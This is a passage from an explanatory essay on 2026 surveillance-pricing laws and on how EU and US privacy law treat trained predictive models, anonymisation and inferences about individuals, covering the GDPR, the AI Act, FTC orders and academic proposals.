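Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed for Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), doubts that surveillance pricing is widespread among mainstream retailers. He distinguishes it from dynamic pricing, in which prices change over time but are the same for everyone at any moment. He says shoppers can hardly detect surveillance pricing because they cannot see the prices on other people's screens. The lack of public evidence is therefore weak evidence that sellers aren't doing it.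 In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

### The laws of 2026

American lawmakers usually call the practice surveillance pricing. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland and Connecticut | Bans | In law before New Jersey's |
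| New Jersey | Fair Price Protection Act, a ban | Signed 23 July |
| Federal (FTC) | Draft policy requiring disclosure | Proposed 19 August; comments closed in September |
| Seattle | Ban covering groceries | Signed in October |
| New York City | Ban on personalised prices in shops and online | Passed 44-5 on 12 November; with the mayor on 17 November |
| New York State | One Fair Price Act, a ban with exceptions | Passed in June; unsigned in mid-November |

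New Jersey's law bars businesses from using information such as location, online activity and past purchases to charge people different prices for the same product. It also bans new electronic shelf labels for a year while a state agency studies them, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

New York City could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has said he supports the bill. Under the city's charter, it becomes law without his signature if he takes no action for 30 days, and 44 votes are more than enough to override a veto. Consumer Reports, in *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation*, warns that Governor Kathy Hochul could weaken the state bill as a condition of signing it, and that a state law that overrides local rules could remove city residents' new protection.

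### Bans, disclosure and discounts

Supporters of bans on personalised pricing argue that customers have lost the advantage of being anonymous when a shop sets its prices. The seller now has a model of thousands of earlier customers, while the buyer knows only the price on the screen. The ZipRecruiter evidence also gives supporters an economic argument, because customers lost overall even though most were better off.

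The FTC cannot ban personalised pricing outright, so its draft policy statement relies on the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. When people reasonably expect a uniform price, a company that personalises the price would have to say so clearly and disclose the basis for it and the types of data used. The commission accepts that prices for insurance and credit depend on the individual. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) quotes a notice the commission would probably accept, which tells customers that the price reflects their estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases from the same account.

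From such a notice, Ruth would know to open a private browsing window or try another shop. It would be less useful to the people a seller can most easily overcharge. The draft's examples, as Willkie (2026) summarises them, include a food delivery company that charges more to customers who seem unable to leave home, a hotel that charges more to someone travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company that charges more when a phone has no rival's app. These customers would learn why the price was high but might still have to pay it. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) therefore urges the commission to go beyond disclosure and limit harmful uses of personal data.

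Critics of regulation worry that it would hurt the customers who now pay less. In *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026), an Uber spokesperson said the city's ban would hurt small restaurants, which use Uber Eats to offer discounts based on people's searches and past orders. Julie Menin, the council speaker who sponsored the bill, replied that it would not affect discounts. In the thermometer example, a strict ban would bring back the single $30 price, and 118 fewer people would buy. Parents in a hurry would gain, and everyone else would lose the $20 price.

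Lawmakers have tried to keep the discounts by exempting them. New York City's bill allows "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", such as loyalty schemes and reductions for students and veterans. A discount for all students is easy to check, but one that depends on a prediction can reproduce the banned practice. The thermometer shop could list the product at $40 for everyone and send a $20-off coupon to visitors who choose standard delivery. Ruth would still pay $40 and the others $20.

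The bill lets shops use purchase history to give different customers different discounts, and Consumer Reports asked the council to close this gap. In its example, a shop withholds a nappy discount from a customer who often orders baby products at night with rush delivery, because it assumes she is a desperate parent with no time to compare prices.

The bill also lets sellers vary prices by location to reflect local supply and demand. People in a district with few grocers and poor public transport may accept higher delivery charges, so a seller could charge the whole district more without profiling anyone in it. Even a household that had never ordered before would pay a price based on its neighbours' purchases.

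## Does the law reach the trained model and its predictions?

The pricing laws of 2026 regulate what a seller does with a prediction. Most privacy law applies earlier, to the records, and only if they concern an identifiable person. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe a hypothetical hospital that trains a depression model on patients' anonymised voice recordings and passes the model to an insurer. Their example helps show where the rules apply.

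### Records and their anonymisation

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The hospital's original recordings are personal data, so the hospital needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6 to process them. Because the recordings concern health, a sensitive category under Article 9, the hospital also needs an exemption, such as the patients' explicit consent.

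Recital 26, in the GDPR's preamble, excludes anonymous information from the regulation. A person counts as identifiable if somebody could pick them out using means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and technology involved. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open to comment until 30 October, explain how to apply this test. For information to be anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. The answer can differ between holders. If a hospital sends an independent research institute records that only the hospital can trace to patients, the records may be anonymous for the institute but personal for the hospital.

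According to the EDPB, identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, with or without their name. An advertising company that recognises a browser by a code is therefore handling personal data, even if the industry calls the code an "anonymous identifier".

Anonymising records is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal ground for that too. It can normally rely on its original ground if the anonymisation serves the same purpose. The EDPB adds that the hospital must tell patients it will turn their data into anonymous data outside the GDPR's scope. The hospital has no duties under the GDPR at this stage to the people who will later phone the insurer, because it holds no data about them.

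The GDPR lets organisations reuse personal data for statistics, but under Recital 162 the results of that work should not be used to support decisions about a particular person. A hospital that relied on this permission to build its model would struggle to justify giving the model to an insurer to assess individual applicants. But a recital only guides interpretation, and a hospital that relied on consent instead would not need the permission.

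### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract contributors' personal data from it or obtain such data by querying it. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators must judge each model separately, starting with whether anyone can single out a person, link records or infer facts. This test is mainly about memorisation. A medical model that suggests tuberculosis because it has retained one patient's diagnosis would probably fail. The hospital model that Stibbe and colleagues audited would be more likely to pass, because it predicted depression about equally often for patients inside and outside its training data.

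The Board's opinion leaves out several issues that matter to the people a model is applied to. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists the exclusions as profiling, automated decisions, sensitive data and whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one.

The EDPB's opinion covers models that a company trained unlawfully. Regulators can order the company to delete the data or even the model. But if the company has since made the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. The GDPR then applies only to personal data that someone feeds into the model.

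The 2026 draft guidelines directly address people outside the training data. One of the EDPB's three criteria for anonymity is that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data in question, rather than on general knowledge or facts about the general population.

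In the Board's example, a bank's anonymised loan file shows that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. The bank uses this to classify a new applicant as high-risk. The bank may refuse the loan because of this inference, but the Board doesn't count the inference as meaningful, because it rests on a general pattern. The loan file can therefore remain anonymous.

When nobody can trace how a system reached a conclusion, the Board suggests drawing the conclusion twice, with and without the person's own record. The 55% estimate in the shopper example passes this test because removing any one contributor barely changes it. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison. The estimate that a fifth of a book club's members have cancer also passes. But the Board defines facts about the population at large as those extrapolated from a sample, and the advertiser in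 the book club example reached every member on its list. The draft doesn't make clear whether the test or the definition would decide the matter.

Another sentence in the draft is hard to reconcile with the loan example. The EDPB treats a data set as plainly not anonymous if someone is clearly using it to evaluate a specific individual. Read literally, this would cover the loan file as soon as the bank consulted it about an applicant. The loan example suggests that the EDPB did not mean it so broadly.

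### Applying the model to a person

The GDPR applies when the insurer runs the model on a caller, whatever the model's own legal status, because her voice and the result are both personal data. The EDPB writes that inferred information "certainly relates to this new individual" even if the data set behind it does not.

The insurer needs a legal ground for analysing her voice. If it recorded the call for another reason, such as training staff, it must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It must also assess the risks beforehand if it evaluates people systematically and bases important decisions on the results. People can object to some kinds of profiling, and companies must always honour an objection to profiling for direct marketing. A shopper could therefore make the retailer stop estimating her chance of illness for advertising. Article 22 also limits fully automated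 decisions, which since the SCHUFA ruling include scores that lenders rely on heavily.

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, adds duties that depend on what a system is for. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, are classed as high-risk. Systems for car insurance, ordinary advertising and shop pricing are not. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep documentation and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties still apply when the data are anonymised, so the AI Act covers part of the training stage that the GDPR does not. But they concern how well a system works more than whether anybody should make the prediction.

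Lenders, life insurers and health insurers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask what part the system played, even if an employee made the final decision.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The law is now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The law also gives companies more room under the GDPR to process data to detect bias, which could make it easier to audit models for discrimination by ethnicity.

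### Sensitive facts that nobody disclosed

A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and the authorities published much of this online. When one head challenged the rule, the Court of Justice of the EU held (case C-184/20, 1 August 2022) that publishing a partner's name was processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. Article 9 of the GDPR therefore also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly.

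The Court applied the same reasoning to shopping in October 2024, in a case about a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon (C-21/23). It held that the order details were health data, even though the pharmacy could not be certain that a buyer would take the medicine. A retailer that uses purchases to predict illness would struggle to argue that it was handling only sales records.

Neither ruling makes clear how strong the link must be. A partner's name is very strong evidence of someone's sexual orientation, while purchases of indigestion remedies are only weak evidence of ovarian cancer. Lawyers disagree about whether to require a substantial probability, an intention to infer the trait, or neither. If intention is the test, a retailer can hold years of purchases without special protection until it runs a model, and regulators would struggle to prove what it intended. If any possibility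 of inferring the trait is enough, almost all data about people become sensitive. Shops might then need explicit consent to keep a receipt linked to a customer, because the exemptions in Article 9 are much narrower than the grounds for using ordinary data.

### Seeing and correcting a prediction

If a prediction about an identifiable person is personal data, that person should be able to see it. The Court's rulings on this are not entirely consistent. In 2014 it held that migrants could not use data protection law to see the legal analysis behind decisions on their residence permits, because the analysis was not itself personal data. In 2017, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, it held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. It added that a candidate could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers.

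Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that rulings by the EU's Court of Justice had left inferences with weaker protection than other personal data. The Court's later rulings on credit bureaus have made it easier for people to get an explanation when a score decides whether they are offered a contract, but it is harder to have a score corrected.

Suppose the retailer has assigned a 55% chance of illness to one of the 9,800 healthy shoppers who show the purchase pattern. If it recorded her as ill, the record is wrong and the retailer must correct it. If it recorded the 55%, it can reply that the figure is accurate for shoppers like her. Holder (2022) observes in *The Legal Status of Inferences* that no organisation can be completely certain that an inference is true, so every prediction leaves some room for this reply. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that a person can demand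 correction of only the method, not the result. But the GDPR also lets people add to incomplete data. Once the shopper has supplied proof that she is healthy, the retailer would struggle to defend an estimate that ignored it.

### How large is the gap?

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that trained models fall into a gap in European law. The table shows where the gap lies in the hospital example, assuming the hospital anonymises the recordings properly.

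| Stage | Does the GDPR apply? | Whom does it protect? | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital records patients | Yes | Patients | No |
| It anonymises the recordings | Yes | Patients | No |
| It trains the model | No | Nobody | From December 2027, if it intends a high-risk use |
| It passes the model to the insurer | No | Nobody | From December 2027, if it intends a high-risk use |
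| The insurer runs the model on a caller | Yes | The caller | From December 2027, for life and health insurance |
| The insurer keeps and uses the score | Yes, probably as health data | The caller | From December 2027, for life and health insurance |

The GDPR applies again when an insurer runs the model on someone, and one could argue that the model harms nobody before then. An insurer that secretly analysed callers' voices for depression would probably break several rules, starting with the ban on processing health data without an exemption.

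Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say this protection comes too late. As in Mühlhoff's 2023 definition for society, they treat the ability to predict as the threat, and they call it "prediction power". When an organisation acquires this power, there is no identifiable person who can object. As the shopper example showed, contributors also cannot disable the model by withdrawing their data one at a time.

This argument is weak as an account of harm, because the ability alone does not injure anyone, but it is stronger as an argument about enforcement. A caller cannot tell that a model is analysing her voice, and in heise online's interview the two researchers stress that limits on what data may be used for no longer apply once the data are anonymous. A regulator could watch one hospital decide whether to release its model, but after the release it would have to find every organisation with a copy.

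The reply also fails when an organisation uses a pattern without singling anyone out. A chain can charge more in the stores that sell the most halal meat without processing any identifiable customer's data, in which case the GDPR doesn't apply to the totals, the model or the price. The law is less clear when an algorithm infers something about a person whom the company knows only through others, for example from a friend's profile. Neither the GDPR nor American law clearly settles that person's position, according to *Privacy by proxy*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The company may not know how to contact that person.

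### The Digital Omnibus

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would no longer count as personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. Courts already accept part of this, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the new wording would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

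The member states rejected the change. Their position, agreed on 21 October 2026 and announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and would let developers use some sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. The European Parliament must settle its own position before the institutions can negotiate. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's talks had paused because of splits in its largest political group.

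A narrower definition would let more organisations train models outside the GDPR. It would change less for the insurer's callers, because the insurer knows who they are.

### Inferences under American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a person's rights over a prediction depend largely on the state. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask for their information are entitled to see inferences the business generated itself, even from public records. A business can protect its formula as a trade secret, but it must justify withholding the inference. Inferences that aren't used to build a profile, such as a full postcode that a shop works out to deliver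 a parcel, are exempt.

The act's right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the person. A retailer could therefore delete a customer's purchases and keep its prediction of her illness. California's Delete Act requires data brokers to delete inferences too. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process deletion requests that residents submit to all of them at once.

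California also defines de-identified data as information that nobody could reasonably use to infer information about a particular consumer. This is more naturally read as protecting the people the data came from, like the EDPB's test, although taken literally it would mean that a model built to predict people's illnesses is not de-identified. A 2024 amendment recognises that an AI system can contain personal information if the system can output that information, which deals with memorisation.

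The Oregon and Minnesota laws that revealed the names of Acxiom's buyers let people ask which specific companies received their data. Oregon lets a company answer with a list of everyone to whom it has disclosed any personal data, so the list may not show who bought one person's predicted income. Minnesota also lets people question the result of profiling that leads to an important decision, such as a denial of housing. They can learn the reason and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different result. If the data used were wrong, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

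All of these rights depend on individuals using them. Data brokers can reconstruct a profile from other sources after someone deletes it, so people cannot complete the task the law has given them. According to the review *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, the article *Brokering Safety* argues that this failure is not caused by people exercising their rights badly.

### Orders to delete a model

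The FTC has sometimes made companies destroy the model as well as the data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The company had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. Orders like this deter companies from collecting data by deception, but they would not apply to a model trained on anonymised records obtained lawfully.

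The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned people the system was used on. The agency alleged that the company's facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that staff had followed some of them around stores or told them to leave. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photos and any models built from them. The FTC relied on its general power against unfair business practices, and it could show real injuries to customers. It would be harder to show injury to Priya, who simply didn't get a loan.

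### Solove's argument that inference defeats consent

Many privacy statutes require companies to tell people what they collect and to let them consent or refuse. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) argues that inference makes a "farce" of this arrangement. Target's customers, for example, never agreed to reveal their pregnancies, and companies can't warn people about inferences that models haven't made yet. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, Solow-Niederman (2022) reached a similar conclusion and added that no individual controls the data that companies can pool from many people.

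Inference also undermines the extra protection that privacy laws give to sensitive data, and Solove sees no easy solution. If a law covers only explicit statements about health, a company can infer the same facts from grocery purchases. Extending the law to any data from which someone could infer health would cover nearly everything, and a company could not know in advance which records to protect.

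He overstates how well models predict by presenting the AUCs from Kosinski and colleagues, 0.85 for political party and 0.95 for race, as the share of people identified correctly. News reports made the same mistake with the 88% for sexuality. Weaker predictions make the problem of definition smaller, because fewer records reveal much about a person. His point about consent also fits the GDPR less well than some other laws, because the GDPR offers legal grounds other than consent, and its rules on fairness and purpose apply even when a customer has agreed to share her purchases.

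Colorado partly avoids the definition problem by regulating sensitive inferences instead of all the data that could support them. For example, a record of someone's movements becomes sensitive when a company uses it to conclude that the person visited a mosque and is therefore Muslim. The company then needs consent unless it meets three conditions: the purpose would be obvious to the person, the company deletes the inference within 24 hours, and it does not share the inference. Companies can comply because they know which inferences they make, but regulators and customers can rarely see what a company calculates.

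### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose making companies justify risky inferences. Their proposal covers inferences that intrude on privacy or could damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question;
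3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

Afterwards, a person could challenge the inference, for example with evidence that it is wrong about them.

A lender turned Priya down because people who shop where she does repaid badly. The third condition would help her little, since the lender's formula may be statistically sound, but the first would let her argue that strangers' debts are not an acceptable reason to refuse her. The healthy shopper with a 55% estimate would benefit from being able to submit contrary evidence.

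Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the proposal would still permit a reliable prediction of a sensitive fact. The objection is only partly fair, because the first two conditions concern acceptability, and a regulator could decide that groceries are never an acceptable basis for inferring illness. But if a company judged for itself whether it met the conditions, it might write the same stock justification for every model. Germany's § 37a avoids this problem for credit scores because parliament decided which facts to bar. A right to challenge an inference also helps only people who find out about it, so shoppers who never see an advertisement would gain nothing.

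### Purpose limitation for models

The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for stated purposes and restricts uses incompatible with those purposes, but that restriction ends when the data become anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to extend the restriction to models. Under their proposal, if the hospital trained its model to help doctors diagnose depression, neither the hospital nor anyone who received the model could use it to assess insurance applicants. In the heise online interview, Mühlhoff also calls for licences that limit what people may do with open data.

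This would protect targets who never learn that a model exists, because a hospital could refuse an improper transfer and a regulator could check the stated purpose without waiting for a complaint.

The rule would do less about models that companies build for an objectionable purpose from the start. A data broker could truthfully state that it trained its model to find people short of money. The rule therefore also needs a list of forbidden purposes, like the one in the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing medical records. The scheme allows broad uses such as research and education, but Ruschemeier explains that it bars the use of its data for credit and insurance contracts or for advertising. She adds that it is unclear how authorities would control anonymised data after an approved user passes it on.

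Limiting models to their original purpose would do little to restrict general-purpose language models, because that purpose is so broad. Zaman and Garimella's model, for example, inferred people's gender, age and country without any training for that task. An insurer could also train its own model on its customers' calls and claims.

Ruschemeier thinks models are easier to regulate than data sets because building them takes substantial infrastructure. This is true of the largest models, but a lender can run a credit formula with three weights in a spreadsheet. She sees no constitutional basis for regulating anonymised data in general, because such data does not generally lead to harm. A strict rule limiting the purposes a model can be used for could also stop useful work. Brewer and colleagues had the women's consent to use their shopping records, but researchers adapting a retailer's existing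 model to detect cancer would need an exception.

### Rules on harmful uses

Another approach is to regulate what organisations do with predictions, whatever data they came from. Solove has argued that privacy law should depend on use, harm and risk instead of on whether data belong to a sensitive category. Bans on personalised pricing and Colorado's insurance law work this way, since they apply whether or not the training records were anonymous.

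The EU has a few rules of this kind. The AI Act bans systems that use people's faces, voices or other biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data. The AI Act's ban does not cover health, so it would not stop the insurer's depression model. It also does not cover inferring religion from purchases. The advertising rule depends on the same uncertain definition of sensitive data that followed C-184/20.

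A ban on a use can protect people whether the model is right or wrong about them. If insurers could not use voice analysis to set premiums, neither a caller with depression nor a healthy caller whom the model misread would pay more because of it. A hospital could still use the model to treat patients. Such a ban separates helpful and harmful uses of the same prediction, which rules based on data cannot easily do.

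To ban harmful uses of a model, lawmakers have to know which uses exist and agree that they are harmful. People may agree that it is harmful to charge a traveller more because she is going to a funeral, but disagree about charging a nurse more for driving at two in the morning. Companies can also get around a ban by switching to a permitted practice, as when a shop replaces a personalised price with a personalised coupon. Regulators also have to detect banned uses, and requiring companies to register models used for pricing, credit or insurance would help.

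Such rules would also fail to cover some wrongs. According to Munch, a shop that tries to find out whether a customer is ill may wrong her even if it never acts on the answer. To cover this, a law would have to regulate the making of the prediction, as Colorado does by requiring companies to delete some sensitive inferences within a day.
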